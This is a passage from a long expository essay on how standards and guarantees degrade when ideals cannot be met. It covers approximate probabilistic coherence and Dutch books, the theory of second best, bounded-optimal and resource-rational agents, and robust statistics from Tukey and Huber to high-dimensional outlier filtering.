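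Sensitivity can belong to the function as well as to the algorithm, where Marr placed it. When the function is sensitive, no algorithm can be accurate if its input is slightly wrong. A steep degradation curve is therefore a reason to look for a better algorithm only after one has checked that the ideal function changes slowly near the inputs in question.

Backward error also depends on a sensible measure of "nearby". Binary search's false report that 12 was absent from the damaged list of 15 entries would be correct if that one entry were changed from 12 to 11.5. But a program that reports every key as absent would also have a backward error of at most one entry on any list without repeated entries, so an error that small doesn't show that a program is good at testing membership. We can credit Disser and Kratsch's search for finding the 12 only by comparing its answer with the correct one.

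## Is coming closer to the ideal always an improvement?

People who can't meet a standard often try to get as close to it as they can. Whether this is sensible depends on what they gain by getting closer. Someone who half learns a language can still use it, but the second choice for a dream job gets nothing. Jackson gives these examples in *Settling the Unsettled* to explain a distinction in *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019), the philosopher Julia Staffel's book on degrees of rationality. Staffel argues that rational belief is like the language, so people who get closer to the ideal get more of its benefits.

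Her ideal is that degrees of belief should obey the axioms of probability. This is probably the best-studied unreachable standard, and it is simple enough that we can check the claim with arithmetic.

### What incoherence costs

A *credence* is a degree of belief, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Credences are *coherent* if they match some probability distribution. For example, the credences in a statement and its negation are coherent exactly when they add up to 1. People are not coherent about everything they have opinions on. Jackson points out that coherence requires a credence of 1 in every logical truth, while most people would understandably give an unproven theorem about 0.5.

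Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and also 0.6 that it won't. They regard 60 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and 60 cents as a fair price for one that pays $1 if it doesn't. A bookmaker who sells them both tickets takes $1.20 and pays out $1 whatever the weather. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a *Dutch book*, and nobody can make one against coherent credences.

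The loss grows with the stakes, so it measures incoherence only if something limits them. Dividing the loss by the total stakes gives 0.2/2 = 0.1, but the result is still 0.1 if the same person is equally incoherent about a second, unrelated matter, because the loss and the stakes both double. If each bet is limited to $1 instead, the loss rises from 0.2 to 0.4. De Bona and Staffel (2021) use this limit in *Updating Incoherent Credences*. The largest sure loss then equals the smallest total change that would make the credences coherent, known as the Manhattan distance. In the rain example, this total is 0.2, whether one lowers both credences by 0.1 or either one by 0.2.

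Incoherence also costs accuracy. A common measure of inaccuracy is the squared error, or Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the credences and the truth, counted as 1 for true and 0 for false. If A is true, credences of 0.6 and 0.6 have an error of 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, and the result is the same if A is false. Some alternatives are:

| Credences in A and not-A | Sure loss | Error if A is true | Error if A is false |
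|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 0.55 and 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.505 | 0.505 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0 | 0.02 | 1.62 |

Whether moving closer to coherence improves accuracy depends on the direction of the move as well as the distance. Moving from credences of 0.6 in both A and not-A to 0.55 in both halves the sure loss and slightly lowers the error, whether or not A is true. Moving to 0.9 and 0.1 removes the sure loss entirely, but more than triples the error if A is false. Even the smaller correction to 0.6 and 0.4 lowers the error if A is true but raises it if A is false. Only coherent pairs with a credence in A between about 0.49 and 0.51 are certain to be more accurate than the original pair.

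The move to 0.5 and 0.5 is safe for a geometric reason. Each pair of credences is a point in the plane, with the credence in A on one axis and the credence in not-A on the other. The coherent pairs lie on the straight line through the two possible truths, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the squared error is the squared distance to the actual one. The shortest path from (0.6, 0.6) to this line ends at (0.5, 0.5) and meets the line at a right angle. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from (0.6, 0.6) to either truth is the squared distance from (0.5, 0.5) to that truth plus the squared length of the path, which is 0.02. Moving to (0.5, 0.5) therefore lowers the error by exactly 0.02, whichever truth is actual.

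De Bona and Staffel proved a general version in 2017 for any finite set of statements and a broad class of inaccuracy measures, including squared error. If the credences move in a straight line towards the closest coherent ones, every step reduces both incoherence and inaccuracy, whatever the truth turns out to be. The closest coherent credences are more accurate than the original ones in every possible case. The theorem also assumes that the inaccuracy measure is convex, so the inaccuracy of a mixture of two sets of credences is never greater than the weighted average of their inaccuracies. Moving part of the way therefore gives part of the improvement. A year later, they showed that at least one route to coherence also reduces the sure loss as it improves accuracy.

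This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that only perfect coherence is worth having. But the theorem compares credences only along one path. It doesn't show that credences of 0.9 and 0.2 are better than 0.6 and 0.6, even though the first pair is more coherent, with a smaller sure loss of 0.1. The error of that pair is 0.05 if A is true and 1.45 if A is false.

Molinari takes up this gap in a 2024 *Synthese* article. He shows that De Bona and Staffel's measure of incoherence, when derived from a measure of accuracy, can be read as the amount of guaranteed accuracy someone misses out on. With squared error, that amount is 0.02 for credences of 0.6 and 0.6, and 0.005 for 0.9 and 0.2. If accuracy is all that matters, more coherent credences are generally better if and only if missing out on less guaranteed accuracy is better.

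That principle has some appeal, because a person who turns down a guaranteed extra $90 seems to make a worse mistake than one who turns down $1. But the first person may still end up richer, because the size of a missed improvement doesn't tell us how good the original option was. Degrees of incoherence seem reasonable for comparing how much people have overlooked, but they are a poor guide to whose beliefs to rely on.

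### When there is other evidence

The nearest coherent pair is a compromise between two opinions about A. A credence of 0.6 in not-A implies a credence of 0.4 in A, and averaging that with the stated credence of 0.6 in A gives 0.5. Averaging makes sense when there is no reason to trust one opinion more than the other. Konek's *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value* examines a case where there is a reason to trust one more.

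Joshua knows that a coin has a 20 percent chance of landing heads. His credence in heads is 0.2, which is right, but his credence in tails is also 0.2, which is far too low. The nearest coherent credences are 0.5 and 0.5. If he moves halfway there, to 0.35 and 0.35, his squared error falls from 0.68 to 0.545 however the coin lands. If he moves halfway to the known chances of 0.2 and 0.8, to 0.2 and 0.5, his error is 0.89 for heads and 0.29 for tails, which averages 0.41 at the true chances. Both moves halve his sure loss. The second has the lower expected error, although it doesn't guarantee that his error will fall.

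Konek also shows that greater coherence can lead to worse decisions. Joshua chooses between two options:

- The first gives 3 units of value if the coin lands heads and 4 if it lands tails.
- The second loses 1 unit for heads and gives 6 for tails.

At the true chances, the two options are worth 3.8 and 4.6 on average. If Joshua decides by his credence in heads, which starts at 0.2, he picks the second option, which is better. He switches to the first once that credence rises above one third, so moving towards 0.5 in both heads and tails eventually makes his choice worse. If he decides by his credence in tails, he starts with the worse option and would switch only if that credence rose above two thirds, which never happens on this path. Judged by the true chances, moving along the path can make his choice in this decision worse but never better.

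Konek concludes that the size of a Dutch book is a bad measure of how well credences guide action, since a conspiracy theorist and an excellent forecaster can both be coherent. He proposes measuring how far a person's choices fall short of the best ones, averaged across many possible decisions. For a statement and its negation, he proves that some small move towards coherence is guaranteed to improve both accuracy and this average, as long as the measures of the two are similar enough. They aren't always similar enough. For example, with credences of 0.9 and 0.2, no small move is guaranteed to improve both the logarithmic and the spherical score, two standard measures of accuracy that can also represent the quality of decisions. Konek's argument depends on the similarity condition, but he says little to defend it.

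Staffel's book already contains much of a reply. As Konek acknowledges, she doesn't offer general advice on becoming more coherent, and she accepts that the best way depends on things like evidence about the chances. Her theory is for evaluating thinkers from the outside. Jackson finds this a little disappointing because the theory is meant for imperfect people, who might have hoped to use it.

A more substantive reply is to include more than coherence in the ideal. Jackson describes a strategy that Staffel favours, in which all the requirements of rationality together determine which credences are permissible, and a person's shortfall is the distance from their credences to the nearest permissible ones. One plausible requirement is that credences match known chances. Joshua's only permissible credences about the coin are then 0.2 and 0.8. In Manhattan distance, he starts 0.6 away from them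 and is still 0.6 away after moving to 0.5 and 0.5, so the move no longer counts as progress. This handles the example well, but the standard is harder to apply because one has to know everything rationality requires before measuring anyone's shortfall.

### When the evidence changes

Babic (2021), in *Approximate Coherentism and Luck*, objects that luck can reverse a comparison between two people. Both are unsure how biased a coin is, so they spread their credence over every possible chance θ of tails, from 0 to 1. A coherent person's spread has area 1. The first person's spread has height 1/(1 − θ) and infinite area. The second's has height 1/√(θ(1 − θ)) and area π, so the second person is less incoherent.

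They toss the coin once and update in the same way, multiplying the height at each θ by the chance of the result given that θ, which is θ for tails and 1 − θ for heads. The second person's area becomes π/2 whichever way the coin lands. The first person's area is still infinite after tails, but after heads their spread becomes flat with an area of exactly 1, which is perfectly coherent. Whether the first person is now more or less rational than the second therefore depends on the toss. Babic thinks a judgment of rationality shouldn't depend on something neither person controls.

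The weak point in this argument is the updating rule. Bayes' rule normally includes a final division that brings the total area back to 1. Babic leaves it out because it would erase the incoherence he wants to track. But without it, coherent people become incoherent too. A flat distribution with area 1 has an area of only 1/2 after one toss, so the rule itself causes some of the incoherence in the example.

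De Bona and Staffel give an example of how omitting the division can lose someone money. Restated with a train, their example gives someone a credence of 0.8 that the train will come and 0.4 that it will come and be full. If it comes, their credence that it is full should be 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, but they plan to skip the division and use 0.4. A bookmaker sells them one ticket for 40 cents that pays $1 if the train comes and is full, and another for 8 cents that pays 40 cents if no train comes. If no train comes, they have paid 48 cents and get back 40. If the train comes, the bookmaker buys a ticket from them for 40 cents that pays $1 if the train is full. The two $1 tickets cancel out, so they again lose 8 cents.

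De Bona and Staffel mention Babic's argument but draw the opposite lesson from the same problem, keeping the aim of approximating coherence and looking for a different updating rule. Their rule is that an incoherent person should plan to update in the way that adds least to the sure loss they could face.

Suppose someone has a credence of 0.9 that the train will come, 0.1 that it won't, 0.4 that it will come and be full, and 0.4 that it will come with room to spare. The last two should add up to 0.9 but add up to 0.8. The closest coherent credences add the missing 0.1 to either of them or divide it between them. With these repairs, the credence that the train is full if it comes ranges from about 0.44 to 0.56, so planning to adopt a credence of 0.5 if it comes adds no incoherence. Planning to adopt 0.3 adds some, although the credences after the update would be coherent in both cases. For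 people who start out coherent, the rule of adding no incoherence gives the same result as Bayes' rule.

Babic also argues that if every update includes the division, all credences with a finite total become coherent after one update, so how incoherent they were beforehand no longer matters. This holds when the only error is that the credences are all too high or too low by a common factor. It doesn't apply to the train example, because no common factor makes 0.4 and 0.4 add up to 0.9 while keeping the credences in the train coming and not coming at a total of 1.

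### The theory of second best

In *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956), the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that when an economy can't meet one of the conditions for an optimum, meeting the others may make things worse. The best achievable arrangement may break all the conditions.

A factory product offers a simple example. Each tonne costs $2 to make and does $6 of damage through pollution. At a price of p dollars, buyers want 10 − p tonnes. The optimum has two conditions: sellers must compete, and they must pay for the damage, for example through a $6 tax. The net benefit to society is the value of the product to its buyers minus the production cost and the damage:

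| | Monopoly | Competition |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on pollution | 1 tonne, benefit $1.50 | 2 tonnes, benefit $2 |
| No tax | 4 tonnes, benefit $0 | 8 tonnes, loss of $16 |

Breaking up the monopoly is an improvement only if the tax is in place. Without the tax, competition lowers the price and doubles output, and each additional tonne does more harm than good. The monopoly's high price had partly made up for the missing tax. A regulator who judged each option by the number of conditions it satisfied would choose untaxed competition over an untaxed monopoly and get the worst of the four outcomes.

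The same can happen to Joshua. Suppose he can't change his credence of 0.2 in tails. He can then become coherent only by raising his credence in heads to 0.8, which increases his expected squared error from 0.68 to 1.04. He does better to stay incoherent and keep his correct credence in heads.

This does not contradict De Bona and Staffel's theorem, because in the theorem all the credences can move at once and in the right proportions. Lipsey and Lancaster's result applies when something prevents that. Babic mentions their theory as a possible reason for incoherent people to give up Bayesian updating as well, but points out that this fits badly with the idea that closer to the ideal is better.

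*Why Ideal Epistemology?* distinguishes ideal from achievable standards in a way that fits these cases. On its account, both standards rank the possible outcomes in the same order, but they hold different limits fixed. For example, Kerry ought to return her library books by six o'clock, but given that it is already 5:40 and she is an hour away, she ought to return them tomorrow and pay the fine. Paying the fine is part of the best outcome she can still bring about, even though the ideal outcome involves no fine.

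For people and computers, one of the main limits is which methods they can carry out. *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition* argues that more accurate methods are often less coherent. One of its examples is a buyer comparing three cars:

| | Price | Safety rating |
|---|---|---|
| Car A | $19,000 | 4 stars |
| Car B | $18,600 | 2.5 stars |
| Car C | $17,800 | 1 star |

A buyer who always takes the cheapest of three cars, A, B and C, is perfectly consistent but ends up with C, which has a one-star safety rating. A more sensible buyer ignores price differences under $1,000 and picks the safer car instead. This buyer prefers A to B and B to C, because in each pair the first car is safer and costs less than $1,000 more. But C is $1,200 cheaper than A, so the buyer also prefers C to A, which makes the preferences circular.

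The paper describes a similar rule for judging which of two cities is larger. A person checks clues in order of reliability, such as whether a city has an airport, and stops as soon as one city is ahead by two clues. A single misleading clue is less likely to decide the answer than if the person stopped at the first clue that separates the cities. But the rule can also lead the person to judge that city A is larger than B, B larger than C, and C larger than A.

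These examples show that a useful method can be incoherent, but not how often accuracy and coherence conflict in practice. The paper supports the accuracy of its city rule with a plausibility argument, not a full study. It also doesn't refute De Bona and Staffel's proof that better credences exist for anyone who is incoherent. Their proof doesn't guarantee that a person has a method for finding those credences with reasonable effort.

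### The best program for the machine

If the limits apply to methods, it makes sense to compare methods. Russell and Subramanian (1995) proposed this for artificial agents in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*. For a machine M, a class of environments E and a measure U of how good the results are, let V(p) be the expected value of U when program p runs on M in E. Program p is *bounded optimal* if V(p) ≥ V(q) for every other program q that M can run. Such a program may still do much worse than one on an unlimited machine could.

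Suppose a machine must read the address on a letter within one second. One program reads 99 percent of addresses correctly but takes 1.5 seconds, and another reads 90 percent correctly in half a second. If these are the only programs available, the second is bounded optimal. Running only the first two thirds of the more accurate program would sort no letters, even though it may look like a closer approximation to careful reading. On a machine twice as fast, the more accurate program finishes in time and becomes the better choice.

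Proving that no other program would do better is usually very hard, so Russell and Subramanian also defined a weaker standard. A program meets it if, on a machine faster by some fixed factor, it does at least as well on all sufficiently hard problems as the best program does on the original machine. This is similar to ignoring constant factors when comparing the running times of algorithms.

Lieder and Griffiths (2020) apply the idea to human thought in *Resource-Rational Analysis*. A strategy is *resource-rational* if no other strategy available to the mind has a higher expected value after subtracting a penalty for the time and effort it takes. Suppose someone estimates the chance of an event by imagining n cases at random and counting how often it happens. If the true chance is one half, the expected squared error is 0.25/n. If each case adds a penalty of 0.0025 in the same units, the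 total is 0.25/n + 0.0025n, which is lowest at n = 10. Imagining 100 cases would cut the expected squared error to a tenth but make the total about five times as high, so by this standard it is better to stop at ten and accept a less accurate estimate.

This standard doesn't require people to do the impossible, but it gives up much of what made the ideal useful. Coherence and correct addition are the same for everyone, while the best program depends on the machine, the environments and how heavily effort is weighed. Finding the best program may also be much harder than doing the task it is for. The standard applies to whole programs, so it doesn't determine whether a particular answer is a mistake. For example, we know that the quick program misreads one address in ten only because we can compare its readings with the correct addresses.

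Resource-rational explanations can also explain too much. Lieder and Griffiths recommend starting with a simple model of a person's limits, comparing its predictions with behaviour and refining the model where they disagree. This can uncover real limits, but with enough freedom to adjust the assumed limits, almost any behaviour can come out as optimal. The calculator that gives 13 for 7 + 5 because of a worn contact is doing the best it can if the contact counts as part of the machine, but making an error if it counts as damage. *Why Ideal Epistemology?* argues that no choice of which limits to hold fixed is privileged. The choice is less arbitrary, and the explanation much more convincing, when the limits are measured independently of the behaviour being explained, as reading speed or memory span can be.

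## How far can a few bad data points move an estimate?

The best method for an ideal problem may no longer be the best when the problem changes slightly. John Tukey showed this in 1960 for taking an average. In his model, most measurements follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and a small fraction ε follow a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation 3.

On clean normal data, no unbiased estimator of the centre is more precise than the mean, whose variance is 1/n for n measurements. The median's variance is about 1.57/n in large samples, so matching the mean's precision with the median takes about 57 percent more measurements. In Tukey's model, a fraction ε of the measurements come from a wider distribution with variance 9, which raises the mean's variance to (1 + 8ε)/n. The median's variance rises less, to about 1.57/[n(1 − 2ε/3)²], because it depends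 mainly on how dense the data are around the centre, and that density changes little. At ε = 10 percent, both variances are about 1.80/n, so the mean is no longer more precise than the median.

Measures of spread are even more sensitive. Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*, recalls a dispute around 1920 over whether to use the standard deviation or the average absolute deviation from the mean. Ronald Fisher pointed out that the average deviation is only 88 percent as efficient as the standard deviation for exactly normal data. But in Tukey's model, the average deviation becomes the better choice once 0.18 percent of the data come from the wider distribution. So few slightly wild values would be very hard to notice in a sample.

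Two bad values in a thousand can change which method is best, and real data often contain more. Hampel collected estimates of the share of gross errors, such as copying mistakes and misplaced decimal points. They ranged from under 1 percent to 20 percent for industrial data and from 8 to 12 percent for a clinic's medical records, and he concluded that 5 to 10 percent was normal. These figures are old and come mostly from spot checks and personal experience, but the exact percentage hardly matters when so few errors can affect the choice of method.

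### What a robust estimator has to do

Hampel reanalysed ten measurements that many textbooks had used as an example of normally distributed data. Each is the difference, in hours, between the extra sleep a patient got from one drug and from another. Eight of them lie between 0.8 and 2.4, and the other two are 0 and 4.6. The mean is 1.58 and the median is 1.30. The 10 percent trimmed mean, which drops the lowest and highest tenth of the data and averages the rest, is 1.40. If someone misplaces a decimal point and enters 46 instead of 4.6, the mean rises to 5.72, but the median and trimmed mean don't change.

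Statisticians usually want a robust estimator to meet three requirements. It should be nearly as precise as the best method on clean data, small deviations from the model should change the estimate only a little, and larger deviations should not ruin it. The mean is ideal on clean data but fails the other two requirements. The median meets both for normal data, but it loses more than a third of the information in a clean sample.

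In 1964, the Swiss statistician Peter Huber found a compromise. His contamination model is

F = (1 − ε)P + εH,

where P is the clean distribution and H can be anything. Each measurement is good with probability 1 − ε and otherwise comes from an unknown source. In Tukey's model, H is a normal distribution with triple the spread.

The mean minimises the sum of the squared distances to the data, and the median minimises the sum of the distances. Huber's estimator minimises the sum of a penalty that is quadratic, t²/2, for a point at distance t up to some cutoff k, and linear, kt − k²/2, for a point further away. A point beyond the cutoff therefore has the same pull on the estimate as a point at the cutoff, however far away it is.

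Huber proved that if the contamination is symmetric around the centre, the right choice of k gives the smallest possible worst-case variance in large samples. For ε = 10 percent, the best k is about 1.14 standard deviations. The variances, multiplied by n, are:

| Estimator | Clean data | 10% with triple spread | Worst symmetric 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.00 | 1.80 | no limit |
| Median | 1.57 | 1.80 | 1.94 |
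| 10% trimmed mean | 1.06 | 1.30 | 1.54 |
| Huber's estimator, k = 1.14 | 1.08 | 1.31 | 1.49 |

Huber's estimator therefore has a variance 8 percent above the minimum for clean data, and any symmetric contamination raises that figure to at most 49 percent. The trimmed mean, which is much older and easier to explain, does almost as well.

A more obvious remedy is to delete the outliers and average the rest. Hampel and his colleagues tested this in a large simulation project at Princeton in the early 1970s. Formal deletion rules did about as well as the best robust estimators when the bad values were far from the others. They did considerably worse when the distribution had somewhat more data than a normal one at moderate distances from the center, where good and bad values are hard to tell apart. A deletion rule gives a value full weight up to a cutoff and none beyond it, so a tiny change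 in one measurement can make the estimate jump. Hampel's own estimators also ignore very distant values, but they reduce the weight gradually.

### Continuity, slope and breakdown

Hampel introduced three concepts, which describe whether the degradation curve is continuous, how steep it is at the start, and where the estimate breaks down completely.

Hampel defined continuity using the Prohorov distance between distributions. Two distributions are within a distance p if one can be turned into the other by moving at most a fraction p of the data any distance and the rest by at most p. His condition requires an estimator's behaviour to change only slightly when the distribution moves a short Prohorov distance. The mean does not meet this condition for any distribution, because moving even a tiny fraction of the data far enough can shift it by any amount. The median meets it for normally distributed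 data, but not for data that are half zeros and half ones, where replacing an arbitrarily small fraction can move the median from 0 to 1.

The slope at the start comes from the *influence function*. Let T(F) be the value that an estimator gives for a distribution F, and let δ_x be a distribution with all its probability at the point x. The influence of x is

IF(x) = the limit of [T((1 − ε)F + εδ_x) − T(F)]/ε as ε goes to 0.

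An estimator's influence function measures how much a small amount of contamination at x moves the estimate, per unit of contamination. For a standard normal distribution, the mean's influence function is x, which has no upper limit. The median's is about 1.25 for every positive x and −1.25 for every negative x. The 10 percent trimmed mean's rises to 1.60 at x = 1.28 and then stays there. If 1 percent of the data are bad and all have the value 100, the mean moves by 1, the median by about 0.013 and the trimmed mean by about 0.016.

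A distant value still influences the trimmed mean, even though it is dropped. When trimming drops a bad high value, it keeps a genuine high value that it would otherwise have dropped. Huber (2002), in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics*, recounts that Tukey had suggested replacing extreme values with the nearest remaining one, to reduce their influence without eliminating it, and that ordinary trimming was found a few years later to have this effect already.

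The *breakdown point* is the smallest fraction of bad data that can move an estimate arbitrarily far. It is 1/n for the mean of n points, about 10 percent for the 10 percent trimmed mean and one half for the median. An estimator that shifts by the same amount as the data can't have a breakdown point above one half, because if half the data are near 0 and half near 1,000, nothing in the data shows which half is bad.

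A high breakdown point doesn't guarantee that the estimate is any good before it breaks down. For the median, we can work out the whole curve. Suppose an adversary replaces a fraction ε of a very large standard normal sample, removing low values and adding high ones. The median then moves to the point that has a fraction 1/2 + ε of the original data below it:

| Data replaced | 1% | 10% | 25% | 40% | 49% | 50% |
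|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift of the median | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 1.28 | 2.33 | no limit |

The curve starts with a slope of about 2.5, twice the median's largest influence, because each replacement removes a value from one side of the median and adds one to the other. With 40 percent of the values replaced, the median has not broken down, but it is off by more than one standard deviation. Huber calls it as foolish to insist uncritically on a breakdown point near 50 percent as to use a method whose breakdown point is below 5 percent.

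### The error that more data cannot remove

Unlike random error, a one-sided bias from contamination does not shrink as the sample grows. Its minimum size follows from the *total variation distance* between two distributions, which is the smallest fraction of the data one would have to replace to turn the first into the second.

Two normal distributions with standard deviation 1, one centred at 0 and the other at 0.28, have a total variation distance of about 0.11. They are close enough that an adversary who supplies 10 percent of the data can make them look identical, by adding to each the values that are more common under the other. Any estimator of the centre must then give the same answer in both cases, even with unlimited data, so it is off by at least 0.14 in one of them. This level of contamination moves the median by at most 0.14, so no estimator has a smaller worst-case bias than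 the median. This possible bias is larger than the median's random error once there are more than about 100 measurements.

*Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) uses this argument to show that an error of order ε is unavoidable for normal data. The unavoidable error is larger when less is known about the clean distribution. Suppose we know only that its variance is at most 1. All the values might be 0, or 1 percent might be 10 and the rest 0, which gives a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 0.99. An adversary who replaces the 10s with 0s makes the second case look like the first, so any estimator is off by at least 0.05 in one of them. For normal data with 1 percent contamination, the corresponding minimum error is only about 0.013.

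When the clean data has bounded variance, the unavoidable error is generally of order √ε, where ε is the fraction of contaminated points. This error goes to zero as ε does, but it grows fastest near zero, with no bound on its slope, so the first 1 percent of contamination can add as much error as the next 3 percent. The guarantee still depends on an assumption about the clean data.

Extreme values can also be genuine. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (Kamath, 2025) explains how to protect an estimate against rare, genuine extremes by splitting the data into groups, averaging each group and taking the median of the averages. Suppose we want an error bound that fails for at most one in 10,000 samples of n points. If only the variance is bounded, the bound is of order 100/√n for the mean and 3/√n for the median of averages. The median does better because one extreme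 value can ruin only its own group's average, and half the averages must be bad to ruin the median.

### Many dimensions

Most modern data sets record many quantities for each item, so an estimate of the mean is a point in d dimensions, one for each quantity. Taking the median of each quantity separately gives an estimate whose error grows with d.

Suppose the good points are standard normal in each of 400 dimensions, and an adversary adds bad points at (1, 1, ..., 1) until they make up 10 percent of the data. Each coordinate's median moves by 0.14, which gives a total error of 0.14 × √400 = 2.8. The mean moves by 0.1 in each coordinate, for a total error of 2.0, so the median does worse here even though it is the more robust method.

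The bad points are also hard to recognise one at a time. A value of 1 is unremarkable in any coordinate, and each bad point is √400 = 20 from the true centre, about as far as a typical good point, so discarding the most distant points doesn't help. The adversary can also scatter the bad points a little so that they aren't identical. The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data, also has an error of order ε√d in the worst case.

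In 1975, Tukey proposed a generalisation of the median that avoids this problem by considering every direction at once. The depth of a point is the smallest fraction of the data on one side of any hyperplane through it, and the Tukey median is the deepest point. Its error from contamination is of order ε in any number of dimensions, which is the best possible. But finding it is NP-hard, so no one knows an efficient general algorithm for it. According to Kamath, until 2016 every method had either a running time that grew exponentially with the dimension or an error that grew with it. In 1997, Huber complained that hardly any proposed method could handle even a medium-sized regression problem with 2,000 rows and 50 columns.

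### Filtering

Two groups found efficient methods in 2016. The method by Ilias Diakonikolas and five co-authors had an error that didn't depend on the dimension, while the error of the method by Kevin Lai, Anup Rao and Santosh Vempala grew very slowly with it. Both methods rely on the fact that bad points can move the mean far only if many of them lie in roughly the same direction from it, which increases the variance in that direction.

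In the 400-dimensional example, the bad points are 20 units from the true centre along the diagonal, while nearly all the good points are within 3. The bad points raise the variance along the diagonal from 1 to about 37. More generally, if a fraction ε of bad points moves the mean by m, they are on average m/ε from the true centre in that direction and add about m²/ε to the variance. Bad points that pull the mean in many different directions may be impossible to identify, but the algorithm can leave them in because their effects on the mean largely cancel out.

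For normal data with variance 1 in every direction, the *filtering* algorithm works as follows:

1. Compute the mean of the points and the direction in which their variance is largest.
2. If this variance exceeds 1 by no more than a constant times ε log(1/ε), return the mean.
3. Otherwise, measure how far each point is from the mean in that direction, and find a distance beyond which there are many more points than a normal distribution allows.
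4. Remove the points beyond that distance and return to step 1.

In the example, the bad points are 18 units from the computed mean along the diagonal, and a single round removes them all. An adversary who divides the bad points among several directions can force the algorithm to take more rounds.

The algorithm will usually remove some good points too. Diakonikolas and Kane prove that when ε is small and there are enough data, at least two thirds of the points removed in each round are bad. If 100 of 10,000 points are bad, the algorithm removes at most 50 good ones in total. The proof requires the good points to be *stable*, meaning that removing any small fraction of them barely changes their mean or their variance in any direction. A large enough sample from a normal distribution is stable with high probability.

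Step 3 doesn't work if we know only that the variance is bounded, because good data may then also have extreme values. Diakonikolas and Kane instead look at the most extreme fraction ε of the points in the chosen direction, and remove each with a probability proportional to its squared distance from the mean. Bad points account for at least half of the total squared distance, so on average the algorithm removes at least as many bad points as good ones. Reducing the points' weights in the same proportions, rather than removing points, avoids the randomness but may take many more rounds.

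The total error has a part of order √(d/n), which is present even in clean data, and a part caused by contamination. The second part doesn't depend on d. When an adversary may inspect the sample and replace a fraction ε of it, its order is:

| What we know about the clean data | No method can beat | Efficient methods achieve | Value of the achieved rate at ε = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, variance 1 in every direction | ε | ε√log(1/ε) | 0.02 |
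| Tails no heavier than normal, variance 1 | ε√log(1/ε) | ε√log(1/ε) | 0.02 |
| Variance at most 1 in every direction | √ε | √ε | 0.10 |

The rates leave out constant factors. For normal data, efficient methods have slightly larger errors than the best possible method. Diakonikolas and Kane report that no efficient algorithm can close this gap if it uses the data only through estimated averages, as a large class of methods does, but not all. The gap disappears if the adversary can only add points and can't remove any. According to Kamath, researchers are still working out how much such limits on the adversary matter.

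### Does it work on actual data?

*Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) tested filtering on normally distributed data with 10 percent contamination in 100 to 400 dimensions. The errors of the ordinary mean, the geometric median and a method that discards distant points all grew with the dimension. The filter's error was almost the same as that of the mean of the good points alone, which is about the best possible.

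But the team first had to adjust the published algorithm, because with the thresholds from the theory it removed no outliers in many realistic cases. They added a search for a threshold that removes roughly a fraction ε of the points, so the user has to know approximately how much of the data is bad. They also chose the bad points themselves, and although they report similar results for several kinds of contamination, this is weaker evidence than a test against someone who knows the algorithm and tries to defeat it.

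They also tested the filter on genetic data from 1,387 Europeans. Earlier researchers had found that plotting these data along their two main directions of variation produces something close to a map of Europe. Adding a small number of artificial points destroyed the map, and a version of the filter for estimating variances and covariances largely restored it. The filter also removed data from some real people, particularly those from Eastern Europe and Turkey. The data included only four people from Turkey, who looked like outliers in a mostly Western European sample.

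A small group that differs from the majority can look just like contamination, which is a problem for any robust method. Hampel notes that robust methods are unsuitable for estimating quantities such as average income, where a few very large values are correct and make up much of the total. If nine people earn $30,000 and one earns $730,000, the mean is $100,000 and the median is $30,000. Someone estimating tax revenue needs the mean, even though it depends heavily on one person.

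### Which changes count as small?

Total variation suits gross errors because it depends only on how many values have changed, not on how far they moved. Errors such as rounding change every value slightly, so researchers measure them with the *transport distance*, or Wasserstein distance, as Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*. This distance is the smallest average distance that the data have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

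Total variation distance and transport distance can rank the same two errors in opposite order. Suppose one of 1,000 standard normal measurements becomes a million. The total variation distance is only 0.001, but the transport distance is about 1,000. Rounding all 1,000 measurements to two decimal places instead gives a transport distance of at most 0.005 but a total variation distance close to 1, because almost every value changes.

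The mean never moves by more than the transport distance, so it degrades gracefully by that measure, although it is brittle in total variation. The median does worse than the mean in transport distance. About 4 percent of a standard normal sample lies between 0 and 0.1. Moving all of those values up to 0.1 shifts the data by an average of only 0.002 over the whole sample, but leaves a gap in the middle. If a few values from just below 0 move up as well, the median jumps to 0.1, while the mean moves by only about 0.002. A quarter of that transport distance can still move the median half as far, so the median's largest possible shift grows like the square root of the transport distance when that distance is small.

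Hampel's choice of the Prohorov distance makes sense because both a few gross errors and slight rounding are small changes under it. The distance is at most 0.001 for the single outlier and at most 0.005 for the rounding. It is about 0.03 for moving the values near the centre, even though that change was small in transport distance. For normal data and small changes, the median moves by at most about 3.5 times the Prohorov distance, while the mean can move by any amount.

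## What happens to a guarantee when the structure it relies on weakens?

Many optimisation algorithms rely on a relation between the numbers in the input. This relation can weaken slightly across the whole input, whereas contamination replaces only some of the data. How much of the guarantee still holds depends on how the proof uses the relation.

The usual example is the travelling salesman problem, in which a salesman must visit each of n cities once and return home, given the cost of travelling directly between each pair. Finding the cheapest tour is NP-hard, and if the costs can be any positive numbers, even getting close is hard. To see why, consider the problem of deciding whether a road network allows a round trip that visits every town exactly once, which is also NP-hard. Let a trip between two towns cost 1 if a road joins them and 1,000n if not. The cheapest tour then costs n if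 the round trip exists and more than 1,000n if it doesn't, so we could use an algorithm with an approximation ratio of 1,000 to tell whether it exists. The same argument works for any constant ratio, so no fast algorithm can achieve one unless P = NP. Few computer scientists believe that P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly.

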